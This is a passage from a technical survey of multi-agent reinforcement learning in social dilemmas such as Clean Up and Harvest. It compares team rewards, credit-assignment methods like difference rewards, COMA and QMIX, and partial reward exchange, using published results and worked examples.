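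Some of these games were not described earlier. In Coins, a player gets a reward of 1 for collecting any coin, but its partner loses 2 if the coin was the partner's colour. In Coop Mining, an agent can mine iron alone for 1, or mine gold with one to three others for 8 each. In Gift Refinement, a token is worth 1 to the agent that holds it, but it turns into three tokens when given to someone else, and those can triple once more. Harvest's apples are in rooms that one agent can defend in the closed version and two can defend in the partnership version. In the Prisoner's Dilemma arena, agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens and are rewarded according to what they hold when they meet.

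The table gives mean returns with standard deviations.

| Game | Individual reward | Team reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 ± 0 | 970 ± 90 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 ± 0 | 420 ± 35 |
| Harvest: Closed | 71 ± 1 | 338 ± 29 |
| Harvest: Partnership | 69 ± 0 | 342 ± 17 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 ± 0 | 505 ± 18 |
| Coins | 39 ± 5 | 164 ± 0 |
| Mushrooms | 232 ± 5 | 398 ± 1 |
| Coop Mining | 446 ± 49 | 726 ± 9 |
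| Prisoner's Dilemma arena | 144 ± 40 | 227 ± 17 |

The team reward gave a higher return in all nine games. Most of the differences in return are far larger than the standard deviations, although the paper does not clearly state how many training runs these cover. The arena result is the least certain.

With a team reward, the number of river tiles the agents cleaned in Clean Up rose from about 9 to 110. On the open Harvest map, about 24 apples remained instead of 1. In Gift Refinement, selfish agents almost never gave a token away, since the giver loses 1 and gets nothing back. With a team reward, each gift raises the giver's own training reward by 2, and the agents learned to give.

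These returns may not be the best the groups could have achieved. In Clean Up, agents that kept part of their own rewards scored considerably higher than 970, so the agents trained on the team reward had learned a worse joint policy than they could have.

### The case against pooling

Hughes and colleagues dismissed this design in 2018 as ineffective, because some agents become idle when others earn the reward for them, and they did not consider it a relevant baseline for their inequity-averse agents. SocialJax shows that "ineffective" was too strong, at least for groups of up to seven. But Hughes and colleagues' supplement also gave four more specific objections, which hold up to different degrees.

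One objection is that pooling rewards assumes away the question of how cooperation arises between individuals. This matters if the aim is to explain human cooperation, as theirs partly was, because people don't receive the group's total reward. It doesn't matter to a company that trains all the robots in its own warehouse and only wants them to work well together. A designer who controls only one of several agents is in between, and can make only that agent prosocial.

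The total may also be unavailable, for example because rewards are private. This is rarely a problem in a simulator, where the designer can see every reward, and agents that stop learning after training no longer need the total. Getting the total is harder when the agents belong to different firms. Du and colleagues describe methods in which agents communicate during training and learn to maximise the group's average reward while keeping their own rewards private. The firms would still have to agree to maximise the average, and a firm that does well under the current arrangement might refuse.

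The most important practical objection is that the team reward is noisy, and the noise increases with the size of the group. An agent's training reward goes up when someone on the other side of the map eats an apple, whatever the agent was doing. Suppose each agent's reward varies independently with variance $\sigma^2$. The total then has variance $n\sigma^2$, while the effect of one agent's action on the total is no larger than before, so the agent needs about $n$ times as many samples to detect that effect equally well. Using the mean doesn't help, because it shrinks the effect and the noise together. Du and colleagues review algorithms that estimate each agent's contribution to the total, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

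Hughes and colleagues' remaining objection is that agents trained on a group reward overfit to their partners. Garrido-Merchán gives a minimal example in which two agents each send a 0 or a 1 and score 1 if the symbols match. One training run may settle on 0 and another on 1, and both runs get a perfect score. But if an agent from one run is paired with an agent from the other, they score 0. This failure doesn't show up in the returns from the separate runs. It can be detected with cross-play, which means testing agents from independent runs together.

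Selfish agents also overfit to the partners they train with, so the problem isn't specific to team rewards. Overfitting does no harm if the group stays together after training. If members will be replaced or will interact with unfamiliar agents, Du and colleagues recommend training with a wide variety of partners, so that an agent can't rely on one group's behavior.

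## Lazy agents and the problem of assigning credit

A team reward gives every agent the same interest as the group, but it doesn't show which agent earned it. If one agent cleans the river while another wanders in circles, both receive the same reward. Du and colleagues give this as the reason teams find it hard to learn to coordinate. Credit assignment means working out which agent's action, at which moment, produced a reward. When it fails, some agents may never learn to contribute, and researchers call these lazy agents. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes them as a persistent problem in teams of language models too.

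### Pairs of agents in a maze

The term "lazy agent" comes from Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. They trained pairs of agents on seven small maze tasks, with ten runs of 50,000 episodes for each. All rewards went to the team, and each agent saw only a small area of the maze. In one task, Fetch, the agents carry objects from a pick-up point to a return point. The team gets 3 for each pick-up and 5 for each return. One version has only a single corridor, so the agents easily get in each other's way.

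Two obvious designs had trouble. In one, each agent learned independently from the team reward, so it was rewarded for things its partner did out of its sight. In the other, a single network chose both agents' actions and learned inefficient policies in which one agent did the work and the other stayed idle. A conflict of interest can't explain this second failure, because there was only one learner and one reward.

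Their own design, value decomposition, estimates how much each agent will add to the team's return and trains these estimates to sum to the team's actual return. In Fetch, each agent's estimate mostly rose just before that agent's own pick-ups and returns, although the reward signal never identified which agent had earned it. Value decomposition generally gave better results than the other two designs, particularly when the agents shared network weights, knew their roles, or could exchange information. Without shared weights, it still produced a lazy agent in the single-corridor version of Fetch. Sharing weights presumably helps because anything one agent learns is immediately available to the other.

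### Why a team reward leaves agents idle

One cause of laziness is the noise that teammates' actions add to the shared reward, which hides the effect of an agent's own actions. An agent that can't detect this effect may settle by chance on a habit, and most habits are useless. The noise doesn't push the agent toward idleness in particular, since the updates still point in the right direction on average.

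An agent can also become idle because its exploration hinders a competent partner. Sunehag and colleagues give the example of a two-player football team whose shared reward is the number of goals it scores. Once one player becomes the better scorer, the other's shots usually lead to worse results, so the weaker player learns not to shoot.

The same thing could happen in Fetch. Suppose an experienced agent earns the team 8 per trip. If a novice enters the corridor, it completes its own trip one time in ten, which adds 0.8 on average, but it spoils its partner's trip half the time, which loses 4 on average. The team reward falls from 8 to 4.8, so the novice learns to stay out. With more practice it might have doubled the team's reward, but it stops too early. The novice's estimate of its own effect is correct, so better credit assignment would only teach it to stay out sooner. It would need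 other help, such as practice without its partner or a network that starts with the partner's skills.

The remaining cause is that an agent receives the team reward whether or not it does anything. Mao, Gong and Xiao (2020) argue in *Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing* that lazy agents therefore have no desire to improve, while diligent agents get low rewards because of their teammates' mistakes. The word "desire" is misleading because any extra effort that raised the team's total would also raise the lazy agent's own training reward.

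Unearned reward can still do harm in two ways. First, when teammates have nearly finished a job, the extra gain from helping is small and hard to detect. Second, learning algorithms tend to make an action more likely if a reward followed it, so an agent that is idle when its teammates succeed may learn to be idle. Most modern algorithms limit this second effect by subtracting the expected reward, so that the policy changes only when the reward is higher or lower than expected.

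Mao and colleagues tested several rewards on routers that split internet traffic among different paths. The team reward was 1 minus the load on the busiest link. They ran ten trials on each of three networks, from simple to complex. With the team reward alone, training converged in three, three and one of the ten trials, in that order. When the researchers added a reward for nearby links and gradually phased it out, training converged in up to nine, nine and six. Mao and colleagues call these experiments preliminary. Noise alone could also keep training from converging, so the failures don't prove that the routers were lazy.

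### Lazy agents, free-riders and specialists

An agent that seems to do nothing may be lazy, but there are other explanations.

| Agent | Would the team earn more if this agent changed its policy? | Would the agent's own training reward rise? |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy agent | yes | yes |
| Free-rider | yes | no |
| Specialist | no | no |
| Spare agent | no | no |

A free-rider learns mainly from its own reward and has found the policy that maximizes that reward. Better training makes it a more effective free-rider, so the designer has to change its reward. A lazy agent already has a suitable reward but has failed to learn from it. Guo and colleagues describe the lazy agent problem as agents benefiting from others' efforts without contributing, which would fit both kinds of agent.

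A specialist, such as the full-time cleaner that Willis and colleagues found in Clean Up, does necessary work that its own environment reward doesn't reflect. Sunehag and colleagues built a more extreme case into a task called Checkers, where a wall of lemons separates two players from some apples. The team gains 10 when the first player eats an apple and loses 10 when it eats a lemon. When the second player eats them, the team gains or loses only 1. The team does best if the second player eats the lemons that are in the way and leaves the apples to its partner. Judged by what it collects, the second player seems to hurt the team, since it loses a point with every lemon.

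A spare agent has nothing useful left to do. If three cleaners keep the river clean and four agents can eat all the apples that grow, an eighth agent can't add anything. A spare agent may look exactly like a lazy one, but changing its training wouldn't help.

### How much noise teammates add

Suppose an agent has two actions, and the better one raises its contribution to the team by $\delta$ on average. It tries each action in $m$ episodes and compares the two averages. If the agents' contributions vary independently with variance $\sigma^2$, as the previous section assumed, the difference between the averages has variance $2\sigma^2/m$ when the agent sees its own contribution and $2n\sigma^2/m$ when it sees only the total. For the true difference $\delta$ to be $k$ standard errors, the agent needs

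$$m = \frac{2k^2 n\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

episodes with each action. With $\delta = 5$, $\sigma = 10$ and $k = 2$, it is $32n$:

| Agents | Episodes per action, seeing own contribution | Episodes per action, seeing the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 | 32 | 160 |
| 20 | 32 | 640 |
| 100 | 32 | 3,200 |

All the agents can learn from the same episodes, so the whole team needs $n$ times as many, not $n^2$ times. But this figure rests on the favourable assumption that the agents' contributions are independent. If luck affects all the agents together, as a run of poor apple regrowth would, the noise grows faster. With a correlation of 0.1 between any two agents' contributions, the total for 100 agents has 1,090 times the variance of one contribution, compared with 100 times if they were independent.

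Yang and Liu (2026) measured this growth in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, using a one-step game in which agents divide demand among resources. When the number of agents rose 300-fold, from five to 1,500, the variance of an agent's learning signal rose about 640-fold, from 8.9 to about 5,700.

Noise isn't the only obstacle, since a total can be uninformative even when nothing is random. Bagnell and Ng, in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, prove this with a game in which each agent has one right action, worth 1, and one wrong action, worth 0. The learner sees only the average. In each trial the average can take just $n+1$ values, so it reveals little about $n$ separate choices. To get close to the best policy, a learner may need at least

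$$m \ge \frac{0.32n - 1.39}{\ln(n+1)}$$

trials. Bagnell and Ng suggest that a city with 100,000 traffic lights might therefore need on the order of 100,000 days of experience. Their formula guarantees only about 2,800 days, because the larger figure leaves out the logarithm and the constant, but even that is more than seven years.

If the learner can observe each agent's own reward, the number of trials needed can grow as slowly as $\log n$. Bagnell and Ng use these individual rewards without making the agents selfish: they treat the rewards as data for a model of the whole system, then choose the policy with the highest total reward. They also tried letting each agent maximise its own reward. This method learned quickly in their test, but it isn't guaranteed to find the cooperative optimum, and in a game like Harvest it leads to depletion.

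Tasks are even harder when all agents have to succeed at once. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) analyses a simple game with two actions per agent, in which the chance that an update points in the right direction falls exponentially with the number of agents. If ten agents choose at random and score only when all of them pick one particular action, they score about once in 1,000 tries. The variance of the updates actually shrinks as agents are added to this game, because the agents hardly ever get a reward to learn from.

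One way to reduce the noise is to leave out of the sum the rewards of teammates that an agent doesn't influence on average, as *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) does. This works well when agents mostly affect their neighbours, but less well in Cleanup, where one cleaner affects everybody's apples.

### Difference rewards and Shapley values

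A more direct repair is to ask how much worse the team would have done without the agent. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed this idea as the difference reward. In the notation of Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, slightly simplified, agent $i$ learns from

$$D_i = R(s, a) - R(s, (a_{-i}, c_i)),$$

where $s$ is the state of the game, $a$ is everyone's actions, $a_{-i}$ is the actions of all agents except $i$, and $c_i$ is a default action such as standing still. The second term doesn't depend on what agent $i$ actually did, so an action that raises $D_i$ raises the team reward by the same amount. If the team reward is a sum of separate contributions, the teammates' parts cancel and so does their noise.

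In an invented case, the river needs two cleaners, and the team gets 60 apples if both agents clean and 0 otherwise. When both clean, removing either one would reduce the team's total to 0, so each agent's difference reward is 60. These rewards add up to 120, twice what the team collected.

That doesn't matter for training, but it would if somebody had to divide 60 real apples. Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, always add up to the total. Imagine the agents joining the team one at a time, and note how much each adds when it joins. An agent's Shapley value is its average addition over all possible orders:

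$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ agents, $S$ is a group that doesn't include agent $i$, and $v(S)$ is what that group would earn. In the cleaning case there are only two orders. An agent adds 0 if it joins first and 60 if it joins second, so its value is 30.

An even split can give an agent the wrong incentive, even though it seems fairer. Suppose one of the two cleaners could leave to collect 40 apples elsewhere, which would reduce the team's total from 60 to 40. The agent would stay under difference rewards, which give it 60 for cleaning, but leave under Shapley values, which give it only 30.

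Neither method helps the agents start cleaning, because a lone cleaner adds nothing and so both methods give it 0. If each agent cleans one time in ten while exploring, both agents clean together only one time in a hundred. In SocialJax's Clean Up, where apples need at least three cleaners, three particular agents exploring at the same rate would all clean at once one time in a thousand.

Both methods also need information that a designer may not have. Each difference reward requires a choice of default action and either an extra simulation or a model that predicts the reward. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the comparison as what the team would have received without the agent, which can differ from what it would receive if the agent stood still in a corridor. Exact Shapley values require the earnings of every possible group, 32 for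 five agents and over a million for twenty, so in large teams designers have to estimate the values from a sample.

Delay causes a more serious problem in social dilemmas. In Cleanup, the team reward at any step is the number of apples agents eat in that step. If a cleaner had stood still, this number would be the same, because the apples its cleaning makes possible grow later. The cleaner's difference reward is therefore 0, while that of an agent eating an apple is 1. This means a difference reward calculated one step at a time is almost the same as the agent's own environment reward, and the original dilemma returns. To avoid this, the designer has to compare what happens over many later steps with and without the agent's action.

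Castellini, Devlin and Oliehoek (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, combine difference rewards with a standard learning algorithm, computing them directly from the reward function. If this function is unknown, a second network learns it. Learning the reward function is easier than learning to predict long-run returns, but the method seems better suited to tasks where an agent's actions affect the team reward quickly.

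### A critic that imagines other actions

Foerster and colleagues avoid the extra simulations with a critic, a network that estimates how much reward will follow from an action. Their method, COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), trains one critic for the whole team. It sees the full state and everyone's actions, and estimates $Q(s,a)$, the team's expected return from that point on. COMA compares the action that an agent took with the average of what it might have done:

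$$A_i = Q(s,a) - \sum_{a'_i} \pi_i(a'_i \mid \tau_i)\, Q(s,(a_{-i},a'_i)).$$

Here $\tau_i$ is what agent $i$ has observed so far, and $\pi_i$ is its probability of choosing each action. The teammates' actions stay fixed. The sum is called the counterfactual baseline. Subtracting it doesn't change the direction of learning on average.

In the two-cleaner case, suppose the other agent is cleaning and agent $i$ cleans with probability 0.1. The baseline is $0.1 \times 60 + 0.9 \times 0 = 6$. Agent $i$'s advantage $A_i$ is 54 if it cleans and −6 if it doesn't, so cleaning becomes more likely. Once it cleans with probability 0.9, the baseline is 54 and the advantage of cleaning is only 6. If the other agent isn't cleaning, the advantage is 0 whatever agent $i$ does.

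COMA needs no default action, and because $Q$ includes later rewards, it can in principle credit a cleaner for apples that grow much later. Its critic takes the teammates' actions as input and outputs one value for each action of a single agent. For five agents with eight actions each, it has eight outputs instead of 32,768.

COMA's weakness is that it relies on an accurate critic. One burst of cleaning changes the team's return only slightly, and if the critic's estimate doesn't capture that change, the cleaner gets no credit. The critic also needs the full state during training, although the agents can act without it afterwards. Foerster and colleagues found that COMA performed better on average than other methods of its type in small battles from the video game StarCraft. In *QMIX*, Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018) objected that such a critic becomes impractical with more than a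 handful of agents.

### Splitting the team's value among its members

Value decomposition doesn't compare alternatives explicitly. It gives each agent a network that estimates a value $Q_i$ for each of its actions, and assumes that the team's value is the sum:

$$Q_{\text{tot}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(\tau_i, a_i).$$

Training adjusts all the networks together so that $Q_{\text{tot}}$ predicts the team's return. Afterwards, each agent picks the action with its own highest $Q_i$. This needs no extra simulations. It also needs no search through joint actions, because $Q_{\text{tot}}$ is the sum of the $Q_i$ and is highest when each $Q_i$ is highest.

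The assumption that contributions add up is often false. Here are the team rewards for two versions of the cleaning case. In the second, an agent that doesn't clean can collect 10 apples elsewhere.

| Alternative to cleaning | Neither cleans | One cleans | Both clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Collecting 10 apples | 20 | 10 | 60 |

In the first version, if each agent cleans half the time, the closest sum predicts −15, 15 and 45, which is wrong but still makes cleaning the better choice. In the second version, cleaning gains 50 if the other agent also cleans and loses 10 if it doesn't, so the result depends on how often the other agent cleans. If it cleans half the time, cleaning looks better by 20 on average. If it cleans one time in ten, cleaning looks worse by 4. Both agents then learn not to clean, although cleaning together would earn the team three times as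 much.

Rashid and colleagues' method, QMIX, relaxes the assumption. A further network combines the agents' values into $Q_{\text{tot}}$, and the only restriction is

$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0,$$

so that a higher value for one agent never lowers the team's. QMIX enforces this by keeping the weights of the combining network from becoming negative. These weights can depend on the full state of the game, for example on how dirty a river is, and each agent can still choose its action separately.

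Rashid and colleagues showed the difference between value decomposition and QMIX with a small game. One agent first chooses which of two payoff tables the team will play. In the first, the team always gets 7. In the second, it gets 0, 1 or 8, and 8 requires both agents to choose the second action. A sum of the agents' individual values can't fit the second table. Value decomposition estimated that table's best outcome at 6.5 and chose the first table, while QMIX learned to get 8. QMIX also did better than value decomposition and independent learners in StarCraft II battles.

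QMIX can represent the first version of the cleaning case exactly, because cleaning never reduces the team reward, but it can't represent the second, where cleaning is better if the other agent cleans and worse if it doesn't. QMIX can't express values for which an agent's best action depends on what its teammates do at the same moment. Such dependence is common in dilemmas with a threshold, such as a minimum number of cleaners.

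### Results in social dilemmas

In SocialJax, Guo and colleagues tested value decomposition and a central critic alongside the individual and team rewards. Their central-critic method, MAPPO, estimates the value of the team's situation from all the agents' observations. Unlike COMA, MAPPO doesn't compare an agent's action with alternatives, so it reduces noise but doesn't identify which agent earned a reward. The table shows how much each group cooperated.

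| Cooperative behaviour | Individual reward | Team reward | MAPPO | Value decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River tiles cleaned in Clean Up | 9 | 110 | 134 | 14 |
| Apples left in open Harvest | 1 | 24 | 18 | 21 |
| Gold mined in Coop Mining | 298 | 522 | 571 | 285 |
| Blue mushrooms eaten | 4 | 20 | 23 | 10 |
| Tokens received in Gift Refinement | 0.03 | 28 | 20 | 0.01 |

Value decomposition gave higher returns than individual rewards in Coins, the Harvest maps, Mushrooms and the Prisoner's Dilemma arena. In Clean Up, Coop Mining and Gift Refinement, its agents behaved much like selfish ones, even though they had learned from the team's return. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the assumption that the team's value is the sum of the agents' values. This fits the results in Clean Up and Coop Mining, where several agents have to act together, and in Harvest, where each agent's restraint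 helps on its own. It's a less obvious explanation for Gift Refinement, where a single gift already raises the total. Value decomposition also used a different kind of learning algorithm from the other methods, which may explain some of the difference in results.

MAPPO performed well in Clean Up and Mushrooms, but its training was less stable, and it did worse than the plain team reward in Gift Refinement and the partnership version of Harvest. Guo and colleagues suggest that a critic that takes everyone's observations as input has more to learn. Neither method was reliably better than the plain team reward.

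### Adding outside knowledge

All these repairs try to extract each agent's contribution from a shared total, and Yang and Liu argue that their signals stay noisy in large teams. Their own method draws on a second source of information. In many engineered systems, a mathematical model can describe a good state of the whole system, such as an even load on a set of servers. Let $x$ be the actual state, $\tilde{x}$ the recommended one, and $z_i$ the change in $x$ that agent $i$'s action causes. The method calculates

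$$g_i = (x - \tilde{x}) \cdot z_i,$$

which is positive when the action moves the system away from the recommended state. It subtracts a multiple of $g_i$ from the agent's usual learning signal. Because $g_i$ involves only the parts of the system that the agent affects, its noise doesn't grow with the team. In the resource game, the variance of this extra signal levelled off at about 2.

Yang and Liu tested the method on agents that assign computing jobs to servers. The scores are negative, and higher is better.

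| Agents | Yang and Liu's method | MAPPO | Independent learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −10.97 | −21.63 | −23.04 |
| 10 | −9.69 | −29.40 | −28.71 |

All three methods did about equally well with two agents, so the advantage appeared as the team grew. The other two methods trained for 2.5 times as many episodes. With 1,500 agents, Yang and Liu's method took about 35 minutes to train on a laptop.

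The comparison is somewhat unequal, because only one method had a model of good server loads. That method also assumes that moving toward the recommended state improves performance. Yang and Liu didn't test it on social dilemmas. A designer could perhaps calculate an ideal stock of apples for each patch in Harvest, but in most dilemmas nobody knows in advance what a good state looks like.

Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023), in *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*, give the full team reward to each agent that helped to cause it and zero to the others. In their simplest version, they use handwritten rules to identify the agents that helped. In a hunting game, for example, an agent gets credit for a capture only if the prey was in its view just before. They then trained a network to infer the same judgements from recorded episodes. It agreed with the handwritten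 rules in 67% to 95% of cases, depending on the game. Most errors gave credit to an agent that didn't deserve it, which does no more harm than an ordinary team reward.

In a StarCraft battle with five agents a side, only two of the five independent learners ever fired while the others wandered about, but with the causal credit all five fired.

The handwritten rules assume that an agent has to be near an event to have caused it. A similar rule for Cleanup, giving credit only to agents that can see the apple, would deny the reward to an agent cleaning a distant river. That agent would then have no reason to clean, and the orchard would soon run out of apples. The 67% to 95% agreement measures only how well the network copied the rules, not whether the rules were right.

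### Checking a trained team for idle agents

The team's total return can be high even when several agents do nothing, so a designer has to examine the agents one at a time. A simple start is to count what each one does. Pina and colleagues counted shots, captures and felled trees per agent over 300 episodes, and so found the three StarCraft agents that never fired. Counts are easy to collect, but they cover only the kinds of work the designer thought to count. If the designer counted only apples collected, an agent that spent all its time cleaning would appear idle.

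A better check is to replace one agent with one that stands still, leave the other policies unchanged, and measure how much the team's total return changes. This change is a difference reward for a whole episode, so it includes delayed effects such as apples that grow after cleaning. The check needs only one extra set of episodes per agent.

| Change in the team's total | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
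| It falls | The agent contributes, even if it collects nothing itself |
| It stays the same | The agent is lazy or spare, or a teammate covers for it |
| It rises | The agent gets in the way or takes too much |

The comparison needs enough episodes. If the total varies with a standard deviation of 100 apples and the agent's contribution is 40, then 100 episodes with the agent and 100 without it give a difference of nearly three standard errors. Ten of each would give less than one standard error, which is too little to distinguish the contribution from chance. A passive agent may also lower the total by blocking a narrow corridor, so the designer should repeat the test with the agent removed entirely.

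If replacing one agent leaves the total the same, that agent may still be contributing, and replacing agents in pairs can reveal this. Suppose two agents share the cleaning when one would be enough. Replacing either has no effect, but replacing both stops the apples from growing. With five agents, there are ten pairs to test.

To tell a lazy agent from a spare one, the designer can keep the teammates' policies fixed and train only the inactive agent for longer, preferably from several starting points. The agent then doesn't have to adapt to changing partners. If the team's total reward rises, the agent was lazy. If it doesn't, the agent may be spare, or it may need a partner, as in the two-cleaner case, where one agent cleaning alone adds nothing. Training two inactive agents together would distinguish these two possibilities.

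## Sharing only part of each agent's reward

A team reward removes the conflict of interest but hides each agent's contribution among everyone else's. Many dilemmas don't need that much sharing. In reward exchange, each of $n$ agents keeps a fraction $s$ of its environment reward and divides the rest equally among the others. If $r_i$ is agent $i$'s environment reward, its training reward is

$$r'_i = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j.$$

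At $s = 1$ the second term vanishes, so the agent is selfish. At $s = 1/n$ each agent keeps $1/n$ of its reward and gives $1/n$ to each of the others, so they all learn from the group's mean reward, which is a team reward. The exchange only redistributes rewards, so the total is the same at every $s$.

### How much an agent can keep

In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, a player that switches to defection raises its own reward by 1 and lowers its partner's by 3. Under reward exchange it gains $s$ and loses $3(1-s)$. Cooperation is therefore better when $3(1-s) > s$, which means $s < 3/4$. At $s = 0.6$, for example, player 1 learns from these numbers:

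| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3 | 1.6 |
| Player 1 defects | 2.4 | 1 |

Cooperating is now the better choice in both columns. At exactly 3/4 the player is indifferent. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) call this limit the self-interest level of the game. It is the largest fraction of their reward that agents can keep while cooperation remains best for each of them, whatever the others do. A high level means that a little sharing is enough.

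With $n$ players, a defection still costs the others 3 in total, but the defector receives only $(1-s)/(n-1)$ of each co-player's reward. It gains $s$ and loses $3(1-s)/(n-1)$, so cooperation is better when

$$s < \frac{3}{n+2}.$$

| Agents | Most an agent can keep | Given to each other agent | Kept under a team reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.2 |
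| 10 | 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.029 | 0.0098 | 0.01 |

The fraction falls quickly, but at the limit an agent always keeps three times what it gives to each other agent, because defecting reduces the others' combined reward by three times what the defector gains. This ratio is easier than $s$ to compare across groups of different sizes.

In Chicken and Stag Hunt, the level for two players is 2/3. When defecting is tempting in these games, it raises the defector's reward by 1 and lowers the partner's by only 2, so the players have to share more than in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

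### Sharing only with the agents that matter

Equal division wastes rewards on agents that have no influence on the giver. Willis and colleagues show this with a three-player game in which a cooperator gives its whole gift of 3 to the next player around a circle. Under reward exchange the limit is 3/5, the same as when cooperators split the gift. But suppose each player gives its share only to the player whose gift it receives. The table below, called a transfer matrix, shows how each player divides its reward:

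| | Share for player 1 | Share for player 2 | Share for player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1's reward | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Player 2's reward | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Player 3's reward | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

If player 3 defects, it gains 1 and keeps 3/4 of that. Player 1 loses 3, a quarter of which would have gone to player 3, so player 3 also loses 3/4. The gain and loss cancel, so players in a circle of any size can keep up to 3/4 of their own rewards without benefiting from defection.

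When cooperators split their gifts equally among everyone, directing reward shares to particular players doesn't help. In the three-player version, a defector reduces each co-player's reward by 1.5, so its shares of their rewards must add up to 2/5 before its loss matches the 3/5 it gains. The 2/5 can come from either co-player or both.

Many real groups probably fall between these cases, with neighbours affecting each other more than distant agents do. Willis and colleagues also studied a ring in which an agent's influence halves with each step of distance. As the ring grows, the limit falls only to 3/7, and agents need to share only with their two immediate neighbours. A large group can therefore cooperate without its agents sharing almost all of their rewards, as long as each agent mainly affects those near it.

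For an irregular game, linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find the best matrix. It has to check every combination of the other players' choices, so the time roughly triples with each added player. A game with 17 players took 86 seconds. At that rate, one with 30 players would take more than four years.

Reward exchange may also leave roles unassigned. In one of Willis and colleagues' examples, a group of three does best when exactly one member defects. Sharing can make all three outcomes with a single defector stable, but the agents still don't know which of them should defect. Unequal transfers can determine this in advance, though each agent then keeps only 3/11 of its reward.

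### Estimating the level in Harvest and Clean Up

A long game has no payoff table for calculating the level, so Willis and colleagues (2025) estimated it by training agents. They started with groups of seven selfish agents, already trained with a curriculum that gradually added players, and lowered $s$ in nine stages. In the first stage, an agent's own reward counted 20 times as much as another agent's, and in the last the two counted equally. Each stage lasted 9,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated the whole process with five random seeds.

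Starting the agents from selfish policies made the test harder. If a group abandons its selfish policies at some value of $s$, cooperation is probably the only outcome that learning can settle on at that value.

The table shows the group's total reward around the point where behaviour changed, with standard deviations across seeds.

| Fraction kept ($s$) | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
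| 0.33 | 295 ± 171 | 3,646 ± 416 |
| 0.29 | 540 ± 45 | 4,173 ± 374 |
| 0.25 | 510 ± 48 | 4,613 ± 439 |
| 0.22 | 524 ± 30 | 4,289 ± 674 |

Willis and colleagues took the level to be the largest $s$ whose average was not significantly below the best average. This gave 0.29 to 0.33 for Commons Harvest and 0.25 to 0.29 for Clean Up. For comparison, the limit in the seven-player Prisoner's Dilemma is 0.33. The change was abrupt in Harvest. The large spread at 0.33 suggests that some groups had recovered and others hadn't, while at 0.29 all five groups had.

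The lower estimate for Clean Up is less certain. It excludes 0.29 because the p-value there was 0.06 and the researchers had set their cutoff at 0.1. With the more common cutoff of 0.05, both games would have the same range, so the results don't show that Clean Up needs more sharing.

The researchers then trained new groups without the curriculum, starting from agents that had only ever played alone. Selfish training again failed to produce cooperation. Both the estimated level and the team reward led to cooperation, and the estimated level gave the best results in both games. Willis and colleagues suggest that it did best because agents can still see how their own actions affect their own rewards. Groups that kept slightly more than the estimated level also learned to cooperate, but more slowly. A designer starting with new agents may therefore need less sharing than one trying to make an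 already selfish group cooperate.

These estimates depend on the learning algorithm as well as the game. Even after sharing, the seven Harvest agents together collected less than one agent did alone. With the team reward, all seven would have received more if six had stayed out of the way while the seventh harvested. Agents trained with a better algorithm might cooperate at a different value of $s$.

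### When partial sharing beats a team reward

Guo and colleagues tried reward exchange in all nine SocialJax games. They described the amount of sharing by how much another agent's reward counts relative to the agent's own:

$$\rho = \frac{1-s}{(n-1)s}.$$

Agents are selfish at a ratio of 0 and share a team reward at a ratio of 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation requires a ratio above 1/3, however many players there are. The table gives mean returns with standard deviations.

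| Game | Ratio 0.25 | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 0.75 | Team reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 1,260 ± 87 | 1,780 ± 340 | 1,310 ± 410 | 970 ± 90 |
| Harvest: Open | 70 ± 1 | 283 ± 42 | 393 ± 21 | 420 ± 35 |
| Harvest: Closed | 191 ± 18 | 311 ± 30 | 323 ± 18 | 338 ± 29 |
| Harvest: Partnership | 136 ± 27 | 292 ± 17 | 328 ± 14 | 342 ± 17 |
| Gift Refinement | 184 ± 27 | 299 ± 25 | 342 ± 65 | 505 ± 18 |
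| Coins | 93 ± 1 | 162 ± 0 | 163 ± 0 | 164 ± 0 |
| Mushrooms | 342 ± 65 | 415 ± 11 | 410 ± 11 | 398 ± 1 |
| Coop Mining | 727 ± 9 | 741 ± 7 | 729 ± 17 | 726 ± 9 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma arena | 233 ± 48 | 260 ± 23 | 226 ± 12 | 227 ± 17 |

In Clean Up, a ratio of 0.5 gave almost twice the return of the team reward. With seven agents, this ratio corresponds to $s = 0.25$, which is within Willis and colleagues' estimate for their version of the game. The spreads are too wide to say that 0.5 is better than 0.75, but even 0.25 beat the team reward by about three standard deviations. In Gift Refinement, by contrast, any reduction in sharing lowered the group's return by at least a third.

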